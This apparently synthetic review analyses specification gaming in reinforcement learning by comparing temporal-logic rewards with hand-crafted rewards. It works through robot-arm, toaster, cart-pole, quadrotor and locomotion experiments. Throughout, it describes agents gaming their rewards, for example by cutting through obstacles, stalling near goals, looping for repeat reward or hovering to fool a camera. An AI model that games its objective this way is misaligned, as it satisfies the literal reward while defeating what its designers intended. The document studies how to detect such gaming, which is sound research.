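# Specification gaming under temporal-logic rewards and hand-crafted rewards: what the experiments show

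## What is compared, and what counts as gaming

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards actions that earn more reward. A designer writes the rule that sets the reward. If the rule captures the task badly, the agent may learn to collect reward in ways the designer did not want. Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking.

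Most designers write the reward function by hand. They choose some terms, such as distance to the target and a penalty for collisions, give each a weight, watch what the agent learns and adjust. A smaller group of researchers computes the reward from a statement of the task in temporal logic, a formal language for claims about sequences of states. Others in this group use a reward machine, a small automaton that gives reward when the right events happen in the right order. They hope that a precise statement leaves the agent less to exploit. To test this, researchers train agents on the same task with each kind of reward and compare their behavior.

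### An arm, a goal and an obstacle

In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) had a learning agent control a simulated robot arm with three joints that moved in a plane. The tip of the arm had to reach a goal while avoiding two obstacles. With only one obstacle, the task is simple enough to write out in full.

At each step, the arm's state consists of its joint angles, the speed of each joint and the position of the tip. The agent chooses an action, here a velocity for each joint, and the arm moves with a little random noise. The agent chooses according to a policy, which gives every action a probability in every state. Running the policy for one episode, say 200 steps, produces a trajectory, and the rewards along the trajectory add up to its return. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard formulation,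 in which a reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is at most 1. Since noise makes episodes differ, the learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return, the average over all the trajectories the policy might produce.

The designer's intention enters this loop only through the reward. If two designers want the arm to do the same thing but write different rewards, they give it different problems to solve.

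### Three ways to write the task

One of the hand-crafted rewards that Li and colleagues wrote gives +5 for every step that the arm's tip spends within 0.2 of the goal, −2 for every step inside an obstacle, and nothing otherwise. The arm can pass through obstacles during training. Suppose the way round an obstacle takes 60 steps and the way through it takes 50, 10 of them inside. In a 200-step episode, the detour scores 140 × 5 = 700 and the shortcut scores 150 × 5 − 10 × 2 = 730, so the best policy under this reward goes through the obstacle. A penalty of 6 would fix this layout, but if the detour took 30 extra steps instead of 10, the penalty would have to exceed 15.

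Their other hand-crafted reward is −a·g + b·o at each step, where g is the distance from the arm's tip to the goal, o is the distance from the tip to the obstacle, and a and b are weights that the designer tunes. If b is larger than a, the arm gets a higher reward by moving past the goal, straight away from the obstacle, than by staying at the goal, because each unit of distance adds b to the reward and subtracts only a.

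In temporal logic the designer states the task as a condition on the whole trajectory. The symbol □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". If the obstacle has radius 0.3, the task becomes

◇□(g < 0.2) ∧ □(o > 0.3)

or, in words, "eventually always be within 0.2 of the goal, and always stay more than 0.3 from the obstacle's centre". Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, offer nearly the same formula, with a trap in place of the obstacle, as a typical requirement of the kind that logic expresses well.

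A formula is true or false of a trajectory, which gives a learner little to go on. Li and colleagues therefore reward the agent with the formula's robustness, a number that is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it, and whose size is the margin. The rules are mechanical. For a comparison such as g < 0.2 the robustness is 0.2 − g, and negation flips the sign. "And" takes the smaller of two margins and "or" the larger. "Always" takes the smallest margin over the remaining steps, and "eventually" takes the largest. Here is a trajectory of three steps:

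| Step | g | Goal margin (0.2 − g) | Smallest goal margin from this step on | o | Obstacle margin (o − 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

"Eventually always at the goal" takes the largest entry of the fourth column, 0.1. "Always clear of the obstacle" takes the smallest entry of the last column, 0.05. "And" takes the smaller of these, so the trajectory's robustness is 0.05, which means the arm did the task by a small margin. If the tip had been 0.2 from the obstacle's centre at step 1, the obstacle margin and the overall robustness would both have been −0.1, however close to the goal the arm finished. The +5/−2 reward gives the original trajectory 5 and the one that clips the obstacle 3.

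The fourth column also shows that, in an episode of fixed length, "eventually always at the goal" means only "at the goal on the last step". Any run of steps that lasts until the end of the episode includes the final step, so its smallest margin can never exceed the final step's margin. An arm that stays away from the goal for 199 steps and reaches it on the 200th and last step satisfies the formula, though the English wording seems to require more.

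A reward machine states the task as a set of situations and the events that lead from one to another. As Toro Icarte and colleagues define it, the machine has a finite set of states, one of them initial and some possibly terminal, together with a rule for moving between states and a rule for the reward on each move. It does not read joint angles. A separate piece of code, the labelling function, inspects each step of the environment and reports which events have just occurred. Their own example is an agent in an office that must fetch coffee and deliver it without stepping on a decoration: a broken decoration ends the episode with no reward, and a delivery pays 1. That machine needs an extra state to record that the agent already has the coffee. The robot arm can do with less:

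| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Tip touches the obstacle | End | 0 |
| Moving | Tip is at the goal and clear of the obstacle | End | 1 |
| Moving | Neither | Moving | 0 |

This machine stops when the tip first reaches the goal, whereas the formula depends on where the tip is at the last step of the episode. To make them agree, the designer would add a "time is up" event and give the reward of 1 only if the tip is at the goal when it occurs. This mismatch is easy to introduce by mistake, and if it goes unnoticed, an experiment meant to compare two notations ends up comparing two tasks. The machine also gives no reward until the end of the episode, which makes learning slow, so designers often add bonuses for progress, called shaping. Potential-based shaping is the kind that provably leaves the best policies unchanged.

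### A definition of gaming

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block over instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such cases to the specification, not the learning algorithm, and add that a very good algorithm may find an exploit that a poorer one would miss.

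Surprise alone doesn't make a behaviour gaming. The same article gives the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, astonishing expert players while serving its designers' purpose. The article acknowledges that no objective method separates welcome surprises from unwelcome ones, so someone has to say what the designer wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent collection, sorts its cases by whether the agent exploited a flaw in the reward signal or broke a constraint that the designers took for granted in the environment, for example through a simulator bug. A better-written reward mainly helps with the first kind.

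Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn the idea into mathematics. They take two reward functions, the true one and a proxy on which the agent trains. Write J₁(π) for the expected true return of a policy π and J₂(π) for its expected proxy return. The pair is hackable, relative to a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

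J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy return but lowers the true return, which measures what the designer cares about. In the robot arm example, suppose the true return is 1 if the arm reaches the goal without contact and 0 otherwise. Switching from the detour to the shortcut then raises the proxy return from 700 to 730 and lowers the true return from 1 to 0.

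Small changes to either reward can make a pair hackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable, because no set of rooms that scores better on the proxy is worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that rewards every room can also be hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable, but if the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy ranks the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above the kitchen.

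These examples allow only a few policies, in which the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set includes every stochastic policy, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank all policies identically or one of them ranks all policies equal. This is because the expected return is a linear function of how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, and two linear functions that differ even slightly in direction will disagree about some pair of policies. The proof covers finite environments and rewards that depend on the current state and action. It also applies to reward machines when the agent's state includes the machine's state, a reformulation that Toro Icarte and colleagues show to be exact.

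The theorem therefore doesn't show which kind of reward is safer. A pair of rewards counts as hackable even if they differ only in how they rank policies that no learner would come across, and Skalse and colleagues call this definition arguably too strict. Hackable means that gaming could happen. For evidence of how often it does, Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built flawed proxies by hand in nine settings and saw reward hacking in five.

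### Telling gaming from a failure to learn

Agents also misbehave because they have learned badly. If an arm halts in front of the obstacle and stays there, one cannot tell from a video whether the reward or the learning algorithm is at fault. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a critique of the reward functions in research on self-driving cars, describes a way to check. A researcher changes the trajectory just enough to remove the odd behaviour, then computes the return of both versions under the reward on which the agent trained. If the odd version scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole, and the agent gamed it. If the odd version scores lower, the agent failed to find a policy that was better under its own reward.

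Under the +5/−2 reward, the halted arm earns 0 and the detour earns 700, so halting is a learning failure. If the penalty were 10,000 per step of contact and noise pushed the arm into the obstacle for one step in every tenth episode, the detour's expected return would fall to 700 − 1,000 = −300. Halting would still earn 0, so it would now count as gaming the reward.

The comparison requires only two trajectories that a person can confidently rank, not a trained agent. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Anyone would prefer the parked car. Of the nine published reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crashing car the higher return.

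The test assumes that the agent could physically have produced the intended behaviour. It should also use the learner's discount factor, since discounting favours earlier reward and the shortcut through the obstacle earns reward sooner than the detour. The intended and actual behaviours can also tie. The arm that loiters until the last step gets the same robustness as one that goes directly to the goal if their margins match, so the reward allowed loitering but did not favour it. If the designer cared about the difference, such a tie still fits the definition of gaming, in a weaker form.

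A more practical difficulty is that authors often don't report the return. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* examined eight papers whose rewards clearly included shaping, and only three reported the return. The others reported measures such as collision rates, from which a reader can't tell whether poor performance comes from the reward or the learner.

### What a formula changes and what it leaves

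The case for logic starts from the weights. The shortcut through the obstacle paid because a sum lets one good buy off one evil. In the robot arm's formula a collision has no price: "and" takes the smaller margin, so contact makes the robustness negative whatever else the arm achieves. Conditions on order are just as direct. To make the arm visit a red goal before a blue one, the designer writes "not at blue until at red", where a designer of distance rewards would have to find coefficients that happen to produce that order. Accumulation goes too. In another case that Krakovna and colleagues describe, an agent in a boat-racing game circled for ever to hit the same green blocks, because each hit paid again. A formula takes one value for the whole trajectory, and going round in circles adds nothing to it. (A reward machine with a paying loop would bring the problem back.)

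Li and colleagues motivate their method with the example of an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for each mess it clears up and so learns to make messes first.

Some weighting remains under robustness, because it compares margins that may be in different units. If a gripper's position runs from 0 to 100 while distances are fractions of a metre, the choice of scale partly acts as a weight. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and they rescaled their margins by hand. Taking the minimum also causes masking, in which only the worst-satisfied part of a conjunction affects the robustness value.

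The formula itself may also be wrong. If the designers of the Lego task had written "eventually the red block's bottom face is high", the arm could still have flipped the block. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, describes a subtler problem, in which a policy satisfies a clause only because the situation it covers never arises. In his example, an agent on a grid must reach a goal, avoid holes and, if it ever steps on an activation square, visit a reset square afterwards. Two routes of eight moves both reach the goal and satisfy the formula with certainty. One steps on the activation square and then resets, while the other avoids the activation square, so the reset clause holds vacuously. The second route is fine if the designer meant the clause as a precaution, but not if the designer wanted to see the reset carried out. The satisfaction rate is the same for both routes.

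The labelling function may also be wrong. Bacchiani notes that a formula can refer to events in the environment only through labels. If the labelling function outputs "at goal" when the tip is only blocking the camera's view of the goal, even a perfect formula will reward blocking the view. Krakovna and colleagues report a similar failure, in which a simulated hand trained on human judgements of its grasping learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be holding the object.

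Even with a correct formula and a sound detector, the agent maximises a proxy, which is a number computed from the formula. Suppose one policy for the robot arm achieves a robustness of 0.05 in every episode. Another achieves 0.18 in half of its episodes and clips the obstacle in the rest, scoring −0.04. The second has the higher average, 0.07 against 0.05, so an agent that maximises expected robustness should prefer it, although it violates the formula half the time. By the test of returns, this is gaming even though the formula is correct.

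Rewards derived from automata have had the same problem. In an earlier method, Sadigh and colleagues translated a formula into an automaton and gave the agent a positive reward for each good transition and a negative reward for each bad one. They claimed that, with suitable settings, the best policy for this reward would satisfy the formula whenever some policy could. Hahn and colleagues showed that the method may fail to find such a policy. They illustrated the problem with two policies. The first is certain to succeed and makes a good transition every ten steps. The second succeeds with probability one half, and when it does, it makes a good transition at every step. The first is better at the task, but if each good transition gives a reward of 1 and failure gives 0, the first averages 0.1 per step and the second averages 0.5.

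Theorists have since repaired much of this. Hahn and colleagues use a different type of automaton and reduce the problem to reaching a target. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) uses a reward machine to convert such objectives into a long-run average reward without changing which policies are best. These results close the gap between the formula and the reward, but they don't correct mistakes in the formula or the detector.

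### Questions for each experiment

An experiment that trains agents on two rewards has two arms, like those of a clinical trial. How much we can learn about gaming from it depends on its design.

- **Did both arms use the same learner?** A stronger algorithm, or a longer run, finds more exploits. Skalse and colleagues point to training curves on which the true return rises along with the proxy for a while and then collapses, so an arm that stopped early may look clean for that reason alone. Memory counts too: an agent that can see the state of its reward machine knows what it has already done, and a rival without that information has a handicap that has nothing to do with its reward.
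- **Who wrote each arm?** Usually the people who propose the logical reward also write the hand-crafted one that it has to beat. A careless rival shows only that careless rewards are bad. The tuning matters as well, since, as *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* argues, a reward that someone has adjusted by watching one algorithm learn will tend to flatter that algorithm.
- **Who judged?** If the measure of success is the formula's own robustness, one arm has trained on the exam. Worse, an agent that games the formula gets full marks from it. A judge that neither arm trained on, such as a person watching the arm or a count of actual collisions, can catch gaming on either side.
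- **Did the authors describe the behaviour, or only score it?** A success rate of 80 per cent leaves open what happened in the other fifth of the episodes. The agent may have frozen, or cut through the obstacle, or found something stranger, and without a description and a return for each there is no way to say whether it gamed its reward or never learned the task.

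## A robot arm trained on a logic formula and on distance rewards

The robot arm in the examples above comes from an early paper that trained agents on a temporal-logic reward and on hand-crafted rewards for the same tasks. Li and colleagues open the published version with reward hacking, in the usual sense of the term, and propose temporal logic as a remedy. Their experiments are small. The hand-crafted rewards contain loopholes that can be found with simple arithmetic, and one of the formulas is also flawed. Because of how the agents were scored, we can't tell whether any of them exploited these weaknesses.

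### A logic for robot tasks

Li and colleagues designed their own logic, truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL), because existing ones did not suit a learning robot. Signal temporal logic, which also works on real-valued measurements, requires a time limit on every temporal operator. In their example, a robot has to put a beer in the fridge. The designer would have to set separate time limits for opening the door, placing the beer and closing the door, and a limit too tight for the robot's hardware would make a feasible task impossible. Two other candidates, bounded temporal logic and linear temporal logic on finite traces, have no robustness value that could serve as a reward.

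A TLTL formula starts from comparisons of the form f(s) < c, where f is a function of the robot's state s and c is a constant. The designer combines them with "not", "and", "or" and "implies", and with the temporal operators "always", "eventually", "next", "until" and "then". "A until B" requires A to hold at every step before B happens, whereas "A then B" only requires A to have happened at least once before B. The robustness of "until" is

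ρ(A until B) = max over t′ of min( ρ(B at t′), min over t″ < t′ of ρ(A at t″) )

For "A until B", the rule considers each step t′ at which B might happen and takes the smaller of B's margin at that step and A's worst margin before it. The largest of these results is the formula's value. The rule for "A then B" uses A's best earlier margin instead of its worst. Both rules work on a trajectory of any finite length, so the designer can apply them to a training episode without modifying it.

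### Two tasks and their rewards

The first task is the one from the earlier examples, now with both obstacles in place. The discrete reward is the +5/−2 rule. The logical reward is the robustness of the same formula with a clause for the second obstacle, and the agent receives it once, at the end of the episode. The continuous reward, of a distance-based kind that Li and colleagues describe as common in the literature, keeps the weights a and b but now adds the distances to both obstacles, o₁ and o₂:

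−a·g + b·(o₁ + o₂)

The second task has three obstacles and three goals, which the arm's tip must visit in the order red, green, blue. The discrete reward gives 5 for visiting goals in the right order, −5 for the wrong order and −2 for being in an obstacle. The continuous reward decreases with the distance to the next goal (weight *a*) and increases with the summed distances to the other two goals (weight *b*) and to the obstacles (weight *c*). A record of past visits determines which goal is next. The formula requires the arm to visit red, then green, then blue, without visiting a goal before its turn, revisiting a goal or entering an obstacle.

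### How the agents learned

All the agents learned by relative entropy policy search (REPS). In each iteration, REPS samples a batch of trajectories from the current policy and gives trajectory i a weight proportional to exp(Rᵢ/η), where Rᵢ is the trajectory's total reward. It sets η to keep the new policy close to the old one, then builds the new policy as a weighted average of the sampled trajectories.

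The policy has a separate command for each time step, plus a fixed correction for the arm's current state. Training changes only the commands and the amount of random variation around them. Because each time step has its own command, the arm can visit three goals in order without remembering which it has visited, so a difference in memory is unlikely to explain the results.

Each training iteration used 20 trajectories. The first task had 200-step episodes and 200 iterations, for a total of 4,000 episodes per run. The second had 500-step episodes and 500 iterations, for a total of 10,000. Li and colleagues repeated each run with four random seeds. For the continuous rewards, they searched a grid of weights and reported the best outcome. They also tested the hand-crafted rewards with a step-based version of REPS, which credits each action only with the reward that follows it. They used the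 episode-based version for the logical reward because robustness is known only at the end of an episode.

On both tasks, the agent trained on the logical reward (robustness) learned fastest and reached the highest final performance. A well-tuned continuous reward did about as well on the first task. On the second task, the logical reward did considerably better than the hand-crafted rewards, and the discrete reward produced no useful policy. The step-based version improved results for the hand-crafted rewards only slightly.

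The paper attributes the discrete reward's failure to sparse returns, and the weighting rule shows why. If none of the 20 trajectories reaches a goal or touches an obstacle, every total is 0, all the weights are equal and the algorithm has no direction in which to improve. Robustness is also given only once per episode, and *Automata-Guided Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Skill Composition* (Li, Ma and Belta, 2017) later criticised it as sparse for that reason. But robustness is graded, so an arm that misses the red goal by 0.3 can score higher than one that misses it by 0.5, and REPS can then give the better trajectory more weight. An agent that earned 0 because it never found the goals did not game the discrete reward, since doing the task would have earned it more.

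### Where the distance rewards leak

The continuous rewards are more suspect because, with some weights, they reward the arm for moving away from the goal. The paper never states which weights the grid search chose, and the following arithmetic is not from the paper. In the first task with a = b = 1, if the tip moves one unit directly away from the goal and both obstacles, the reward changes by −1 + 2 = +1. With two obstacles, such a move increases the reward whenever b is more than half of a.

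Suppose the two obstacles, each with a radius of 0.3, are close together on the same side of the goal and about 1 unit from it. The table compares three places where the tip might come to rest, assuming it got there without passing near an obstacle.

| Resting place | Continuous reward per step | Robustness of the trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| At the goal | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.2 |
| One unit behind the goal, away from the obstacles | −1 + 2 + 2 = 3 | −0.8 |
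| One unit to the side of the goal | −1 + 1.4 + 1.4 = 1.8 | −0.8 |

The arm behind the goal has gamed its reward, because it gets more reward there than it would at the goal. The arm at the side would have gotten more reward at the goal, so it has failed to learn. Both have a robustness of −0.8, so they look the same on a learning curve that plots robustness.

How much reward the arm can gain by retreating from the obstacles depends on their layout. If they were on opposite sides of the goal, moving away from one would bring the tip closer to the other, so retreating along that line would gain nothing. The arm's limited reach also caps the reward it can get by retreating.

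The continuous reward for the second task has a worse problem, because it can drop when the arm reaches a goal. Suppose the three goals are 1 unit apart, all roughly as far from the obstacles, and a = b = 1. An arm that hovers just outside the red goal, 0.2 from its centre, receives about −0.2 + 1 + 1 = 1.8 per step, not counting the obstacles. Once it touches red, green becomes the next goal and red becomes a goal to avoid, so the reward drops to about −1 + 0.2 + 1 = 0.2. The arm then has to travel to the edge of green to get back to 1.8, and touching green causes another drop. The published reward has no bonus for completing a visit or the whole sequence.

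In this layout, the arm gets more reward by waiting outside the red goal than by doing the task. The drop is (a + b) × 0.8, so no choice of positive weights removes it. An arm might still gain by moving on if the later goals were much further from the obstacles. Stalling like this could explain some of the logical reward's large lead on the second task.

Li and colleagues do not report any arm retreating from the goal or stalling. They present the simulated results as learning curves and refer readers to a video, without saying what the unsuccessful arms did. The grid search would also have removed the clearest cases, because any weights that made the arm back away from the goal would have scored badly and been discarded. The rejected runs might have shown how often agents game distance rewards, but the paper reports only the best ones.

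### Toast

Li and colleagues then used a real Baxter robot, which had to put a piece of bread into a toaster. The formula requires the robot never to hit the table or the toaster, to reach the slot eventually, and to keep its gripper closed until then and open afterwards. The formula does not include the bread, whose position they did not track.

The hand-crafted reward used for comparison increases with closeness to the slot and distance from the toaster, and includes a penalty based on how far the gripper is open. The penalty is proportional to how far the gripper is open until it has come within 3 centimetres of the slot's centre, and to how far it is from fully open after that. The authors tuned the three weights by hand and again reported the best outcome. Both agents trained for 80 iterations of 10 trajectories, each about six seconds long.

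In ten trials of each policy, the one trained on the logic formula succeeded every time. The one trained on distance rewards failed to learn the task because, according to the paper, it could not learn when to open the gripper.

That failure could be gaming. The hand-crafted reward measures distance in metres and the gripper's position on a scale from 0 to 100. With equal weights, an arm that waits 4 centimetres from the slot with its gripper closed loses 0.04 per step for its distance to the slot, or 4 over an episode of 100 steps. If it goes in and its gripper is still closed for a single step after the penalty switches, it loses 100. The toaster term, also in metres, is too small to change the comparison, so the arm earns more by never attempting the release. With a much smaller gripper weight, this incentive disappears. The paper doesn't give the weights or say whether the failed robot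 stopped short of the slot or opened its gripper at the wrong moment, so the robot may have been gaming the reward or may simply have failed to learn the task.

Li and colleagues describe only one unwanted behaviour in any detail, a minor quivering in the robot trained on the formula. They attribute it to the lack of a limit on joint effort in the formula and suggest adding one. The hand-crafted reward had no term for joint effort either. The quivering did not stop the robot from placing the toast, and nothing in the formula favoured it, so it is at most a tie, the weaker form of gaming. The robustness score could not have revealed the quivering, because the formula does not measure it.

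### When one reward marks both agents

In the simulated tasks, Li and colleagues compared results only by robustness. They explain that the three rewards are on different scales, so comparing raw returns would be meaningless. They chose robustness because a value above zero guarantees that the trajectory satisfies the formula, whereas the meaning of the hand-crafted rewards depends on their weights.

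The guarantee covers only the formula, and the formula for the second task does not quite match its description. The clause against revisiting goals requires that, whenever the tip is in a goal, it is never in that goal from the next step on. Taken literally, this forbids the tip from spending two consecutive steps in the same goal. Suppose an arm visits red, green and blue in the right order, avoids every obstacle and pauses for two steps at the centre of each goal. Most people would say that it had done the task, but its robustness is −0.2, which counts as a violation. An agent trained on robustness can learn to leave each goal after one step, while an agent trained on another reward may score lower for breaking a rule that the designers probably never meant to impose.

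Average robustness also differs from the success rate. If nine out of ten trajectories satisfy the first formula with a margin of 0.1 and the tenth ends far from the goal with −2, the average is −0.11, which is below zero. Among successful trajectories, robustness also rewards keeping well clear of the obstacles, which the discrete reward does not require. Training on robustness optimises the agent for exactly this average.

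The paper reports the robustness of trajectories from the agents trained on hand-crafted rewards, but not how the hand-crafted rewards score trajectories from the agent trained on robustness. Those scores could have been calculated from the existing trajectories and would have allowed the test of returns, with the logic-trained arm supplying the better behaviour for comparison. Without them, the experiment supports a claim about learning, namely that with this algorithm and this amount of training, robustness led to trajectories that satisfied the formulas better, especially when the order of events mattered. It does not establish that the hand-crafted agents gamed their rewards, or that the logic-trained agents would not have gamed a flawed formula.

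### A follow-up without a hand-crafted rival

Li, Ma and Belta (2017), in *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, trained a simulated car on two similar tasks, one with a single goal and the other with three goals in order. They compared a new algorithm with REPS, but both algorithms learned from the same formulas. They cite the robot arm paper for the comparison with hand-crafted rewards. They again used robustness to evaluate the results.

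In the follow-up, Li and colleagues also use "reward hacking" more loosely, for cases where a higher expected return does not necessarily mean that the agent satisfies the specification better. They judge the agent against the written specification rather than what the designer wanted, so exploiting a badly written formula would not count as reward hacking.

The new algorithm needs a reward that changes smoothly, so the paper replaces each maximum with (1/β) log Σ exp(βx) and each minimum with −(1/β) log Σ exp(−βx), where a larger β gives a closer approximation. In the first task, the car must eventually reach the goal and always avoid the obstacle. "Eventually" calls for a maximum over time, but the paper's printed reward uses the smoothed form of a minimum throughout. A maximum and a minimum need exponents of opposite sign, so the intermediate logarithms and exponentials don't cancel here,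 although the paper says they do because β is the same everywhere. The printed reward therefore corresponds to "always be at the goal and always avoid the obstacle".

A car that starts elsewhere cannot satisfy that, but it loses least by driving to the goal quickly and staying there, which also satisfies the original formula. The error may be only in the paper. If the code had it too, the car was trained on a different task from the one its designers had written, and the mistake would have been hard to notice because the car still succeeded.

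## Signal temporal logic rewards on control tasks

Li and colleagues rewarded the robot arm with its robustness once per episode, so every action in a 200-step attempt got the same credit or blame. Later researchers wanted a reward at every step. Most wrote their tasks in signal temporal logic (STL) and treated the time limits that Li and colleagues had objected to as optional. To score a single step, they had to change how they turned a formula into a number, and some of these changes let an agent get more reward by doing the task badly.

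### Scoring a sliding window

In 2019, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, in *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, scored short stretches of a trajectory instead of whole episodes. Their formulas have the form "always φ", where φ is a smaller formula. Once a stretch of, say, 15 steps is complete, the method scores each step by the robustness of φ from that step to the end of the stretch. They call this bounded horizon nominal robustness (BHNR), and later studies use it as a baseline.

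The learner adds these rewards up, whereas "always" is scored by the smallest. A trajectory with nine steps at a margin of 0.3 and one at −0.5 earns 2.2, while a trajectory with ten steps at 0.1 earns 1. Only the second satisfies the formula, but the first earns more, so good steps can again outweigh a bad one. The meaning of "eventually" also changes, because on the last step of a stretch "eventually slow" means "slow now".

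Balakrishnan and Deshmukh ran two experiments, each with a hand-crafted arm that used the same learning algorithm and settings. In one, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The hand-crafted reward gives 1 for every step on which the pole is within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2 units of the centre, and −10 otherwise. The formula is stricter:

always ( eventually (speed < 0.01) ∧ angle < 2° ∧ distance from centre < 0.5 )

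They say they added the speed clause because agents trained on the usual reward tend to let the cart drift slowly until the episode ends, which they call reward hacking. If a step lasts a fiftieth of a second, a 500-step episode takes 10 seconds, and a cart that drifts at 0.1 units per second ends up 1 unit from the centre. It earns 500, the same as a stationary cart. The hand-crafted reward therefore allowed drifting but didn't favour it, so this is the weaker form of gaming.

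The experiment doesn't show whether the formula stopped the cart from drifting, because the plots show only how long the pole stayed up and how much reward the agents earned, not the cart's speed. A drifting cart can keep the pole up just as long as a stationary one. The agent trained on the formula kept the pole up for longer from early in training. The hand-crafted reward is almost a count of balanced steps, so this agent did better on the measure the other agent was trained to maximize, which is good evidence that it learned faster. A cart can also satisfy the formula's "eventually slow" clause without ever settling, because a cart that rocks rapidly back and forth almost stops each time it changes direction.

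In the other experiment, a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) had to fly to a random goal. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh took the hand-crafted reward from other researchers' work on quadrotors. It is a weighted sum of penalties for distance, tilt, turning rate and speed. Their own formula requires that, at every moment, the drone come within 5 centimetres of the goal within the next five seconds, and that it never turn faster than 5 degrees per second.

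The paper reports that the logic-trained agent learned faster and reached a higher reward, and concludes that the formula performs much better than the hand-engineered reward. The evidence is one plot of reward, normalised because the two rewards differ greatly in scale. If each curve shows an agent's own reward, the higher curve means only that this agent came closer to the top of its own scale. It doesn't show which drone flew closer to its goal, and the paper gives no distances, arrival times or descriptions of flights.

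The settings also don't match the formula. The simulation runs at 200 steps per second and the stretches are 100 steps long, so the reward covers at most the next half-second. The agent therefore trained on getting as close as possible within that half-second, rather than on the formula's "within five seconds".

*Training Agents to Satisfy Timed and Untimed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hamilton, Robinette and Johnson, 2022) presents STLGym, a software tool that automatically converts STL specifications into rewards of this kind. According to the abstract, agents trained with the tool satisfy specifications better than agents trained by traditional approaches, but it gives no figures and describes no behaviour. Success is again measured by the specification. The chapter with the same title in Hamilton's dissertation, *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber-Physical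 Systems* (2022), covers a pendulum and a cart-pole. Its case studies include sparse versus dense rewards, scaling, and retraining an agent for a new goal. The tool lets users set weights, which default to 1, so a designer may still end up choosing numbers by hand.

### How the worst margin hides the others

The quadrotor formula combines a distance with a turning rate, so its robustness depends on the units. Suppose the drone comes no closer than 3 metres to its goal during a stretch and is turning at 30 degrees per second. Its distance margin is 0.05 − 3 = −2.95 metres, and its turning margin is 5 − 30 = −25 degrees per second, or about −0.44 radians per second.

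| Behaviour | Robustness, turning rate in degrees | Robustness, turning rate in radians |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m away, turning at 30°/s | −25 | −2.95 |
| 1 m away, turning at 30°/s | −25 | −0.95 |
| 3 m away, turning at 20°/s | −15 | −2.95 |

When turning is measured in degrees, flying 2 metres closer does not increase the drone's reward. With radians, flying closer increases the reward, but turning more slowly does not. The choice of units therefore determines which clause is masked. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh acknowledge that variables on different scales contribute disproportionately to robustness and can make training erratic.

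Masking can also favour the wrong behaviour in an agent that has learned well. Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, call this effect shadowing. They trained six simulated robots, each with five versions of robustness computed from the same formula. The designers of these benchmarks want the robots to move forward as fast as possible without falling. For a four-legged robot called Ant, the formula requires the forward speed to exceed 0.2 at some point in every few steps and the body's height to stay between 0.2 and 1. The height margin is at most 0.4, halfway between those limits, so once Ant's speed reaches 0.6, going faster cannot raise its robustness.

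All five arms in this comparison use temporal-logic rewards. Singh and Saha used the benchmarks' hand-crafted rewards as one of several evaluation measures, along with distance covered. They also measured every agent's average robustness under the ordinary rules of minimum and maximum. This is the reward that the agents trained on ordinary robustness received, so the figures allow the test of returns. The comparison below is between those agents and agents trained on SSS, a new version of robustness that Singh and Saha propose.

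| Robot | Trained on ordinary robustness: average robustness | Distance | Trained on SSS: average ordinary robustness | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 7.30 | 308 | 12.04 | 542 |
| Hopper | 0.68 | 12.1 | 0.69 | 17.3 |
| Ant | 0.32 | 35.0 | 0.30 | 85.0 |
| Humanoid | 0.28 | 6.7 | 0.27 | 26.8 |
| Swimmer | 0.37 | −1.6 | 0.37 | 7.2 |

(The sixth robot, Walker, has a printed robustness of 0.71, which its formula cannot produce, since its height limits of 0.8 and 2 allow at most 0.6.)

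The slow HalfCheetah would have earned more by running like the fast one, so it failed to learn. Its formula has only one clause, so masking between clauses can't be the reason. The slow Ant and Humanoid, by contrast, earned slightly more of their own reward than the fast versions while covering less than half the distance. Judged by returns, they gamed a logical reward if the designer wanted speed. The slow Ant still walks, so this is a mild case, and the differences in robustness are only 0.02 and 0.01. The reported spread comes from 100 test episodes of a trained agent, so it is a poor guide to how much the results would vary between training runs.

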